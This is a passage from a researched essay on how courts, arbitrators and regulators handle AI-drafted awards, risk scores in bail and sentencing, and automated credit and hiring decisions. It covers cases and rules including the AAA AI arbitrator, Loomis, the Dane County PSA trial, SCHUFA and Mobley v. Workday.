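It would not remove that finding altogether. Searching for legal authority can show a judge that a first view is wrong, and Jeanniot skipped that step. If he had searched and found nothing, he might have reconsidered. Nobody has tested his account under oath, and the court had to decide based on an award whose only legal support was fictitious. His duty of secrecy, which exists to protect his independence, also kept out the only witness who could have explained how he worked.

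### An arbitrator that starts with a machine's draft

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit body that administers arbitrations, offers a service in which AI openly writes the first draft of the award. *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025) announced the service, called the AI arbitrator. Special rules for it took effect on 18 February 2026.

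1. Both sides must consent. If the respondent declines, the case goes to an ordinary AAA arbitration. According to Mondaq's *Keeping Up With The Machines* (2026), what they consent to is a preliminary AI decision that a human arbitrator then reviews, revises and issues.
2. The parties exchange written submissions and evidence, with ten business days for each round. There is no hearing.
3. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and legal authorities, and the parties correct its summaries.
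4. A human arbitrator, whom the AI picks from the AAA's list and to whom the parties may object, reads the summaries and the parties' comments. The arbitrator then confirms how the AI should structure its analysis.
5. The AI analyses the dispute and drafts an award, with citations to the record.
6. The human arbitrator revises or rejects the draft, and signs and issues the final award.

The AAA trained the system on more than 1,500 of its past construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The system began with low-value construction disputes between two parties, which arbitrators could decide on documents alone. The AAA's page, *AI Arbitrator*, now lists commercial disputes too. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026) reports that the AAA considers the system "not suitable" for cases with live witnesses or complex facts.

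Based on early testing, the AAA estimates that its AI arbitrator saves 35 to 45 percent of the cost and 20 to 25 percent of the time of an ordinary documents-only case. As of March 2026 it had not produced an award, partly because both sides have to agree to use it, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026). No award appears to have been reported since.

Consent answers Sheehan's main objection. Osman chose a person but, according to the court's findings, unknowingly received a machine's reasoning. Parties who use the AAA's system know that a machine will write the draft, and they can correct the system's account of their case before it starts drafting, an opportunity most litigants don't have with a judge.

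But the parties have also agreed to human review. If an arbitrator signed the draft unread, the parties would not have received the procedure they chose, and a court applying Sheehan's reasoning could annul that award as well. Omer Er, a New York lawyer quoted in *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator* (Mealey's International Arbitration Report), expects losing parties to allege improper delegation even with the safeguards. French law may set a firmer limit, because it allows only a natural person to serve as an arbitrator.

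### What courts allow their own judges

In March 2026 the newspaper La Presse reported that a Québec judge's decision had also cited cases that did not exist. According to The Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges' reasoning* (2026), the episode added urgency to work the courts had already begun. On 4 September the province's Court of Appeal, Superior Court, Court of Québec and municipal courts announced joint guidelines for their judges, *Lignes directrices sur l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative par les juges*.

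The courts advise judges not to use generative AI to do legal reasoning, assess evidence or credibility, work out who should win, or write any part of the reasons. Under strict conditions, a judge may consider using it for minor tasks, such as building a chronology from facts the judge has already identified, summarising a document without interpreting it, or finding a passage in a particular file. The judge must check every result against the source and may not blame the tool for an error.

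Even the permitted uses are narrow. AI may correct the grammar of something a judge has written, but not of a draft judgment. Judges also should not give a tool their notes on a pending case. According to an annex, these restrictions cover nearly all material connected with a judge's deliberations. One reason for the caution is that the courts have not yet given judges a secure AI system of their own.

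The guidelines distinguish between two kinds of selection. AI may help with "descriptive" selection, which means restating what someone said and in what order. Only the judge may perform "normative" selection, which means deciding what is relevant or credible. This distinction is sensible but hard to maintain, because a two-page summary of a two-hour testimony omits most of it, and choosing what to omit requires some judgement about what matters.

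The guidelines are recommendations, and the annex is an optional self-assessment checklist for judges. One item is whether the judge formed their own analysis before consulting the tool and kept a record of it.

Earlier, in October 2025, the Superior Court had approved a pilot that let some 20 judges use AI for research, translation and draft judgments, but not to decide cases, according to *Quebec Superior Court launches AI pilot project* (Millán, 2025).

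Judges in England and Wales have more freedom to use AI. Their official guidance, revised in October 2025, also warns against relying on it for legal research and analysis, but accepts it as a potentially useful secondary tool. Judges have a secure version of Microsoft's Copilot Chat on their work devices. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a tax tribunal judge, Christopher McNall, said he had used it to summarise the documents in a dispute over disclosure. He explained that he was deciding the matter on paper with no witnesses to assess, that he had checked the summaries, and that the decision was his own. A Québec judge probably could not have used the tool, because the guidelines there rule out giving it confidential or identifiable information.

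Rules for judges may also not cover the people who work for them. In a 2026 survey by Canadian Lawyer, only three courts said they had rules on how law clerks, the young lawyers who research and draft for judges, may use generative AI. Two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, withdrew error-filled rulings in July 2025. They later told the Senate that an intern in one office and a law clerk in the other had used AI to help prepare the rulings.

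### A judge who leaves everything to AI

In the United States, a losing party who suspects that the judge never looked at the case and sues the judge will almost certainly fail. In *Phillips v. Parlade* (2026), in the federal trial court in Nevada, a judge accused of leaving a ruling entirely to AI remained immune from suit.

The result follows from an old rule that American judges are immune from claims for damages over their judicial acts, even malicious ones, unless they had no jurisdiction at all. In the leading case, *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), an Indiana judge had approved a mother's request to have her 15-year-old daughter sterilised, without holding a hearing or telling the girl. The Supreme Court held that he was immune because approving petitions is something judges normally do and the mother had dealt with him in his role as a judge.

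The test in *Stump* for a judicial act depends on the kind of act, not on how well or how thoughtfully the judge performed it. Issuing a ruling is plainly a judicial act, so it is hard to argue that a judge who lets a machine decide has not performed one. The rule exists because judges who could be sued by every disappointed party might decide cases to protect their own savings.

Immunity protects the judge from paying damages, but the loser can still ask the judge to reconsider the ruling or can appeal it. An appeal works well against a wrong ruling but poorly against a correct one that no human thought about, since appeals courts often uphold a correct result regardless of how it was reached. A complaint to a judicial conduct body is better suited to a correct ruling made without human thought. Sheehan quotes New York's Commission on Judicial Conduct, which treats it as fundamental that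 judges exercise their powers without "undue or unauthorized reliance upon non-judges". Such a body can discipline a judge for delegating even if the ruling was sound, though the person who complained gets nothing from it.

### Does revising a good draft count as deciding?

Judges signed opinions drafted by others long before AI. In 1957 William Rehnquist, a former clerk at the U.S. Supreme Court and later its Chief Justice, complained in a magazine article that the clerks' political views could influence the Court's work. As a justice, he nevertheless had his clerks write first drafts. He defended this by saying that the justices had already voted and he had told the clerk how the opinion should go.

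Arbitrators have had the same argument about tribunal secretaries, who are supposed to do administrative work but sometimes do much more. In 2014 a tribunal ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to former shareholders of the oil company Yukos. Russia objected that the tribunal's assistant had billed about 3,000 hours, more than any of the arbitrators, and hired a linguist who concluded that the assistant had written most of the award's main chapters. The Hague Court of Appeal rejected this objection in 2020, reasoning that arbitrators may have an assistant draft parts of an award if they adopt the text as their own.

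The English High Court took a similar view in *P v Q* (2017). The chairman of a tribunal had meant to email his secretary to ask for a reaction to a letter from one of the parties, but sent the email to the wrong person. The judge said it was best for secretaries to offer no views on the substance of a case, but that asking for their views did not prove the chairman had failed to make up his own mind.

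The Supreme Court of Canada tolerated even more in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital* (2013), where the trial judge had copied 321 of his 368 paragraphs from the winning side's submissions. The Court disapproved, but held that copying alone did not show that he had failed to consider the issues. Sheehan said that the chosen arbitrator must write the decision, which sounds stricter, but he accepted that clerks and researchers may help if the arbitrator stays responsible for the text.

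So a person can decide a case without having written the reasons. The clerk and secretary cases require that someone with authority exercised their own judgement, and revising a draft can satisfy that. But not every machine draft can be treated as a clerk's draft.

 

A clerk usually starts drafting after the judge has reached a view, and can explain the reasoning behind each paragraph. An AI draft may arrive before the decision-maker has formed any view, already polished and proposing an outcome. The Québec guidelines warn of "cognitive anchoring", the influence of a first answer on later thinking. An arbitrator who reads a persuasive draft first may check it for mistakes without ever considering the case from the other side.

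By this measure, Jeanniot's method, if he has described it truthfully, was better than the AAA's in one respect, because he formed his view before using AI. The AAA's arbitrator sees the parties' corrected summaries and approves the structure of the analysis before the draft exists, but *AI Arbitration Explained*, another AAA page, places the arbitrator's deliberation after the draft. The AAA's method is better on consent and checking, where Jeanniot failed.

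The AAA could narrow the gap by having arbitrators read the submissions and write down a provisional outcome, with brief reasons, before they ask for the draft. They could still change their minds afterward. This would reduce the promised savings, since much of the cost of an arbitration is the arbitrator's time, but an arbitrator without time to form a view would not have time to review the draft either.

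A provisional note would also be useful as evidence. If the draft is good, the signed award won't show how carefully the arbitrator reviewed it, and Jeanniot's use of AI came to light only because his citations were false. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* asks how anyone could detect excessive reliance without such errors, and better tools will make fewer of them. Mayer Brown advise arbitrators to keep a record of how they used AI. A note written before the draft would be stronger evidence than anything an arbitrator could say afterwards. The secrecy of deliberations would normally keep that note from the parties, so the law would have to specify who may read it and when.

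## Risk scores for bail and sentencing

American criminal courts have used machine recommendations for years, in enough cases for researchers to measure how judges use them. The recommendation usually comes with a risk score, which estimates how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date. The judge keeps the authority to decide. In the best-known ruling on these scores, *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that a judge may consider a score when choosing a sentence but may not let it determine the sentence.

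### What the court allowed in *Loomis*

Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report on Loomis's background with a COMPAS assessment attached. COMPAS is a commercial program made by Northpointe, and Wisconsin's Department of Corrections used it to plan offenders' supervision and treatment. It uses a defendant's criminal file and an interview to score, from one to ten, the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently. Loomis scored high on all three.

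The report carried a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether someone should go to prison. The prosecutor still cited them as sentencing factors. Judge Scott Horne ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history under supervision, and risk tools suggesting that he was "extremely high risk to re-offend". Horne imposed two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

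Loomis argued that using the score violated his right to due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Northpointe treated its formula as a trade secret, so he could not check whether the score was accurate. He had a right to an individual sentence, but the score described a group of similar offenders. The program also took his sex into account.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments. Loomis had seen the same assessment as the judge and could correct any wrong answers about his criminal record. Using group data would threaten his right to an individual sentence only if the score was the deciding factor. Taking sex into account made the predictions more accurate, since men reoffend more often than women, and Loomis had not shown that Horne relied on his sex.

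However, the court restricted how judges may use COMPAS. A score may not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. It may help a judge assess whether the offender can live safely in the community under supervision, but it may not settle that question. The judge must also explain what other factors independently support the sentence. Any background report containing a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and warn the judge that:

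- Northpointe has kept secret how the program weighs its factors.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders, not a particular high-risk person.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the program rates too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin's population.
- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

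The U.S. Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, according to Wikipedia's *Loomis v. Wisconsin*.

### Could anyone tell if a judge broke the rule?

Horne had cited the score as one reason for refusing probation, which meant prison. The Wisconsin Supreme Court still found no violation. Horne had given other reasons, and he said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the score. The court concluded that he had given the score little or no weight.

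Horne's statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without the COMPAS score is weak evidence that the score made no difference. It concerned a situation that never arose, and he made it after Loomis had challenged the sentence. He may well have been right, since Loomis had a long record and his lawyer conceded that he would not have contested the same sentence if nobody had mentioned COMPAS. But a judge who had relied heavily on the score could sincerely say the same thing, because it is hard to know which of several reasons determined a decision.

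Requiring judges to cite independent factors does not help much, because the factors they usually cite are not independent of the score. COMPAS risk scores depend largely on criminal history, so a judge who sees a high score will nearly always find a criminal record to cite as well. Loomis's assessment listed 12 earlier arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. Judge Horne said the score "reinforced" his view of the other factors, but to some extent he was counting Loomis's record twice.

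Two justices wrote separately about this difficulty. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack said that judges may "consider" a score but not "rely" on it, because relying means depending on it. The distinction is clear in principle but hard to check on appeal, because an appeals court sees only the words the judge chose. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wanted judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. A judge could meet that requirement with a standard paragraph, but even that would give an appeals court something to examine. She also complained that the justices did not understand COMPAS. They had asked both sides' lawyers how it worked and received few answers, yet the court had refused a brief from Northpointe.

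A score's influence is easier to detect across thousands of cases than in one. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined bail decisions in a large American city and found that the release rate fell by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the algorithm's recommendation switched from release to detention. The drop shows that the recommendation changed some decisions, but it doesn't identify which ones. An appeal concerns a single defendant, and the drop can't show whether the judge would otherwise have released that person.

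### A randomised trial in Dane County

Another Wisconsin court, in Dane County, ran an experiment with a different tool, the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). The PSA uses a person's age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risk of missing court, committing a new crime and committing a new violent crime. A fixed formula turns the scores into a recommendation for either cash bail or release on a signature bond, which requires no deposit. A judge or court commissioner decides between the two soon after the arrest. For two and a half years, half of the eligible defendants, chosen at random, had a PSA at their first hearing, according to Clark-Bernhardt (2019), in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

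The Associated Press (2019) described one of these hearings. The defendant had three pending cases, one of them over a fight with his fiancée, and had missed a court date. Commissioner Brian Asmus said it was "a close call" and that he would "go along with the Public Safety Assessment". He ordered a signature bond.

Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases from the trial. These are interim data, covering about 40 percent of the cases enrolled. The 2024 preprint by Ben-Michael and colleagues gives the counts:

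| PSA's recommendation and judge's decision | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both chose a signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| PSA chose cash bail, judge chose a signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| PSA chose a signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Both chose cash bail | 149 | 173 |

Judges who had not seen the PSA disagreed with it in 30 percent of cases, and judges who had seen it disagreed in about 24 percent. Seeing it made almost no difference to how often judges required cash bail, which was in about 25 percent of cases in both groups. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36 percent.

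An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), also found that the PSA had little overall effect on judges' decisions. It found some signs that the PSA made judges more lenient towards women at every level of risk and stricter towards men it rated as risky.

These judges rejected nearly a quarter of the recommendations they saw, so they were not rubber-stamping them. Automation bias would not predict that many rejections. It is much harder to establish whether the judges were right to reject them.

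### Misconduct that nobody can observe

A defendant in jail cannot miss a court date or commit a crime on the street, so researchers cannot observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because outcomes, or "labels", exist only for the defendants a judge chose to release.

Suppose a judge and an algorithm each choose 80 of the same 100 defendants to release. The judge's choices take effect.

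| Who would release them | Defendants | Number who commit misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and algorithm | 70 | 9 |
| Judge only | 10 | 3 |
| Algorithm only | 10 | Unknown, because they are in jail |
| Neither | 10 | Unknown, because they are in jail |

Of the 80 defendants the judge released, 12 misbehaved, or 15 percent. The algorithm would have released 70 of the same defendants, 9 of whom misbehaved, and 10 whom the judge detained. It is unknown how many of those 10 would have misbehaved, so the algorithm's failure rate could be anywhere from 11 to 24 percent. The algorithm was better than the judge if fewer than three of them would have misbehaved, and worse if more than three would have. Data about the people the judge released cannot settle this.

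The random assignment in Dane County avoids part of the problem. Because chance decided which cases came with a PSA, about the same share of defendants in each group would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Suppose that share was 75 in every 100. If judges gave signature bonds to 55 of those 75 without the PSA and 57 with it, they demanded cash unnecessarily from 20 defendants without it and 18 with it. The difference would be two whatever the true share was. Researchers can therefore tell whether the PSA reduced mistakes without knowing how many mistakes either group of judges made.

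Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant difference in how often judges made the wrong choice with and without the Public Safety Assessment (PSA).

The trial included no cases decided by the PSA alone, so the researchers could only calculate a range of possible results for that comparison. The range was narrow enough to show that always following the PSA would have imposed unnecessary cash bail on more people than the judges did. The researchers gave the same facts to Llama 3, a 2024 language model, and it was also harsher than the judges, though a newer model might do better.

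Whether the PSA's extra severity is a fault depends on how bad someone thinks it is to demand cash unnecessarily, compared with releasing someone who then offends. On the researchers' estimates for new crimes, the judges did better than the PSA alone if the first mistake is at least 1.78 times as bad as the second. Below that ratio, the results were inconclusive. The team did not find the PSA alone better at any ratio it tested.

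### Judges who override a better predictor

Angelova and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion about judges after studying 37,855 cases decided by 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm the city developed scored each defendant and recommended detaining about 16 percent of them. The judges overrode 12 percent of its release recommendations and 54 percent of its detention recommendations.

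An override can come from a different prediction or a different tolerance for risk. To separate the two, the researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had released the 85 percent with the lowest scores. A judge who ranks defendants in the same order as the algorithm but is stricter would do as well as the algorithm in this comparison.

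The researchers still faced the selective-labels problem. Without a way around it, their data were consistent with anywhere from none to 98 percent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. They relied on the court's rota, which assigned defendants to judges more or less at random. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so the outcomes in their cases approximate how that whole group would behave if released. They plotted misconduct against release rates across all the judges and extended the line to a release rate of 100 percent.

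Angelova and colleagues estimated that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm. On average, judges' discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent. They also estimated that 69 percent of judges did worse than if they had released the same number of people by lottery, but this figure is rough, with a margin of error of about 28 points either way. The 90 percent figure is more robust. It fell to 87 percent when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and assumed the best case for judges beyond that. The later version in the *Review of Economic Studies* keeps the 90 percent estimate.

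This result need not contradict the one from Dane County, where the tool alone did worse than the judges, because the two studies tested different things, as well as different tools and courts. The Dane County study tested the PSA's actual recommendations, including how readily it recommended cash bail. Angelova and colleagues moved the algorithm's cut-off to match each judge, so they tested only how well it ranks people. A tool can rank defendants well and still recommend detaining too many of them. The ranking comes from data, but the cut-off is a policy choice about how much risk to accept, so evidence that an algorithm ranks people better than judges do doesn't show that its designers should choose the cut-off.

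### What the better judges did

The remaining 10 percent of judges did better than the algorithm. They overrode it about as often as the other judges, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. An institution that only counts overrides would therefore be unable to tell good review from bad.

The better judges made better use of facts that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance than the weaker judges did to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less to demographic factors such as race. They also ordered treatment or counselling more often and set money bail less often. Weaker judges also overreacted to alarming cases. After hearing about a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they detained more low-risk defendants in unrelated cases.

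Years of experience, political party and a law degree did not predict which judges did better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

The researchers could estimate the share of good judges more reliably than they could identify which judges were good. A judge's results in the first half of the period helped to predict the second half, but most individual estimates were too imprecise to rely on. A court would therefore do better to teach every judge which extra facts are useful than to let only the better judges override the algorithm.

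### Sentencing in Virginia

Virginia gave its judges risk scores for felony sentencing, partly to send fewer people to prison. The state explicitly told judges that the scores were meant to reduce the prison population, according to the abstract of a 2021 talk by Stevenson, *HDSI's 5th Anniversary Keynote* (Harvard Data Science Initiative). In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores, but found no detectable improvement in public safety or the incarceration rate. An earlier version of the paper reports that defendants with high scores got longer sentences, those with low scores got shorter ones, and judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

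Stevenson and Doleac took the pattern in the judges' departures from the recommendations as a sign that the judges had aims besides preventing crime. That makes the Virginia results harder to evaluate than the bail results. A bail judge in the mid-Atlantic city has one legal task, to release most people while keeping misconduct low, so more misconduct at the same release rate means worse decisions. But a sentencing judge may have a good reason to accept a somewhat higher risk of reoffending.

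Reviewing the field in *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) concludes that decision aids have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and that substantial gaps remain in research on how judges respond to them.

### Should the more accurate party decide?

The Minneapolis Fed's *Who decides?* calls the decision to set money bail "at its heart, a prediction". If so, there is a strong case for letting the better predictor make it. Angelova and colleagues estimate that automating release decisions would have prevented about 300 offences and missed court dates a year in the city they studied, without detaining more people. Keeping judges in charge also harms people, including low-risk defendants who are jailed because a judge overestimated their risk.

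The argument is much weaker for sentencing. The Wisconsin Supreme Court listed the purposes of a sentence as deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping offenders away from the public, and a risk score bears on only some of them. These purposes can conflict when a defendant is young. His age helps raise his COMPAS violence score, even if he has never committed a violent offence. But a judge may think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old and give him a shorter sentence, knowing that he is more likely to reoffend, and a more accurate score would not prove the judge wrong.

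A judge's hunch about a defendant comes partly from experience with other people. This weakens another argument made by defenders of judges, that a defendant deserves individual treatment rather than a statistic about people like him. A hearing can add facts that the score leaves out, and the better bail judges used such facts well. But judges in that city usually made up their minds from a written report before the defendant appeared by video link, and the hearing generally lasted less than five minutes.

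A better argument for keeping the judge is that judges give reasons and defendants can appeal. If a reason is mistaken or unlawful, the defendant can point to it and a higher court can order a new sentence. A defendant cannot do that with a secret formula. COMPAS has a secret formula, but not every algorithm does. The mid-Atlantic city's tool adds up points for listed facts such as earlier convictions, and the city's judges had the list and could work out the score themselves. Anyone who can see those points knows exactly why the score is high, whereas nobody could say for certain what explained Horne's sentence.

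In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, a talk on the Dane County work, Imai (2025) gives another possible reason for leaving such decisions to people: we may want to hold "someone, rather than something, accountable". But a recommendation can change how much blame a judge expects. The economist Alex Albright studied bail in Kentucky, where judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in borderline cases. Albright thinks one explanation is that judges expect less blame for a mistaken decision if the algorithm recommended it.

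Judges' concern with blame also shows around elections. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote, and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so accountability to voters did not make the judges' decisions more accurate.

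For bail, a legislature could instead make a recommendation to release binding below a published score, and require a judge to hold a proper hearing and give reasons before detaining anyone above it. Legislators would then be accountable for the cut-off and judges for each detention. The rule would need an exception for facts the score leaves out, because it would otherwise free some dangerous people, such as a defendant with a low score who has threatened a witness. Judges should have to give written reasons that a higher court can review each time they use the exception, since most of the judges in the mid-Atlantic city used such facts badly. A legislature could not use this arrangement for sentencing, because no score measures how much punishment someone deserves.

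## Credit scores and job screening

In lending and hiring, one company often produces a score and another acts on it. When a rejected person complains, the company that produced the score can say that it only supplied information, and the company that used the score may be unable to explain it. European judges have addressed this by treating some scores as decisions. In the United States, a similar dispute over job applications is still before a court.

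### A refused loan in Germany

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One of the regulation's examples is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents.

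SCHUFA, a German credit agency, uses the behaviour of people with similar characteristics to predict whether someone will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, identified in court papers as OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and told it to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and described its methods in general terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions about contracts.

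The data protection authority in the state of Hesse took no action against SCHUFA. OQ challenged this before a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score could itself be an automated decision. In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023), usually called *SCHUFA*, the CJEU examined the three conditions in Article 22 and held that it could.

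1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated profiling.
3. The decision must significantly affect the person. The Wiesbaden court had found that a bank refuses the loan in almost all cases where the score is too low. Because the bank "draws strongly" on the score, the score itself significantly affects the borrower.

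The court applied the second condition to SCHUFA's calculation, not to what the bank did with the score. The result would therefore have been the same if a loan officer had signed each refusal, as long as the officer nearly always followed the score.

The CJEU also wanted to close a gap in protection. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information. The bank might have to, but would generally not have it, because SCHUFA keeps its method secret.

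Scoring of this kind is now unlawful in the EU unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulated how companies use scores but not how agencies produce them. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

Verfassungsblog (2023), a German blog on constitutional law, points out that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about how lenders behave. If SCHUFA sends the same score to a bank that rejects nearly everyone below a certain level and to a landlord who weighs it with other factors, the court's reasoning makes the score a decision in the bank's case but probably not in the landlord's. SCHUFA's legal duties then depend on how its customers use the score, which it may not know.

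A bank could still argue that its loan officers independently decide to refuse applicants with low credit scores. But the officers would have to show their own assessments, and it would be a strange coincidence if those assessments almost never contradicted the score.

### What the agency must explain

*SCHUFA* did not settle how much an agency has to explain. The CJEU considered that question in a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), an Austrian operator refused the customer, CK, because she had failed an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, even though her credit score was good.

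The court ruled in February 2025 that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The German data protection site datenschutz-notizen quotes the main passage, which requires an account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A general description of credit scoring, like the one OQ received, would not meet that standard, because CK could not learn from it why someone with a good score had failed.

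Handing over the algorithm would not be enough either, since most people could not understand it. The court suggested that a company might instead tell people how far different data would have changed the result. An agency could say, for example, that an applicant would have passed with one fewer missed payment. If she made a payment that the agency recorded as missed, she can demand a correction. If the agency discloses that a different postcode would have changed the result, she may have grounds to challenge the method itself.

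A company that considers information about how its credit scores work a trade secret must disclose it to an authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). Eric Loomis had no comparable protection against the secrecy of the COMPAS formula.

### When a person's involvement counts

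Article 22 does not apply if a person takes a real part in the decision. A company could exploit this by paying someone to click "approve", so courts and regulators have had to say how much the person must do.

One of the first important rulings came from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal in April 2023. Uber had closed the accounts of several drivers in Britain and Portugal after its software detected signs of fraud. The company said that specialists in Kraków had investigated. In 2021 a lower court had accepted this, noting that two employees had to agree before Uber removed a driver. The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the employees' role to be much more than symbolic, and ordered the company to explain its decisions to the drivers. In October 2023 an Amsterdam court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply.

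Uber lost because it could not prove that the Kraków staff had worked carefully, though they may have. A rule that two people must agree is little proof of careful work if both may simply have accepted the software's finding.

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but on 5 February 2026 it replaced Article 22 with four new articles.

- Article 22A defines a decision as solely automated if "there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision".
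- Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use especially sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnic origin.
- Article 22C requires safeguards for every significant automated decision. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.
- Article 22D lets ministers make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement.

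The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), interpreted these terms in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says that a reviewer should:

- assess the decision at a point when this can still affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks
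- take account of the data and factors behind the decision.

The reviewer has to do this for every person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked cases have had no human involvement. Review must also come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or entering the data does not count as human involvement. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee as repeatedly late. If the human resources manager reviews the records and then decides to issue a warning, a human has made the decision.

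These criteria do not mention workload, so a well-trained manager with full authority but only 15 seconds per case would meet most of them. The ICO advises organisations to record how the human took part. That record would be much more useful if it included how long the review took and which recommendations the reviewer rejected and why.

The guidance was still a draft in August 2026. Consultation had closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the ICO planned to finish the guidance that summer. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September (UK government, 2026, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator*).

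The ICO also examined recruiters' practices in *Recruitment rewired*, for which it spoke to 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. Its main finding, quoted by Chambers, was that many employers using automated recruitment "are likely relying on solely automated decisions", with no meaningful human involvement. Many apparently did not realise this. The regulator ordered some employers to change their practices, and 16 companies acted on its recommendations, according to MLex's *UK companies told to review use of automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026). Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is nationally.

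### *Mobley v. Workday*

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has a finance degree and has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose software employers use to collect and screen applications, and that every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he had applied. Another was for a job at Hewlett Packard that, he says, had the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

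In 2023 Mobley sued Workday rather than the employers. He alleges that its tools disadvantage Black, older and disabled applicants. Workday denies this, and its defence resembles SCHUFA's. It said in a statement quoted in The Spokesman-Review's *AI weeds out older and minority job applicants, lawsuit against Workday claims* that its tools "don't make hiring decisions" and that its customers keep full control.

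American federal law has no equivalent of Article 22, so Mobley has to rely on laws against discrimination. These mainly bind employers, and Workday was not his employer or a prospective one. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of his claim in January 2024 but let him revise it, according to the law firm Proskauer.

In July 2024, Judge Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California let the case proceed in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss*. The statutes define "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers have handed it one of their traditional functions, such as rejecting candidates. She thought Mobley had plausibly alleged this.

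The judge had asked Workday's lawyer about a hypothetical vendor that knows its tool will screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and sells it to employers who do not know. The lawyer conceded that the employers would be liable for intentional discrimination only if they knew, so if the vendor could not be liable either, nobody would be. The CJEU had found a similar gap in *SCHUFA*, though there the borrower would have lost an explanation rather than a discrimination claim.

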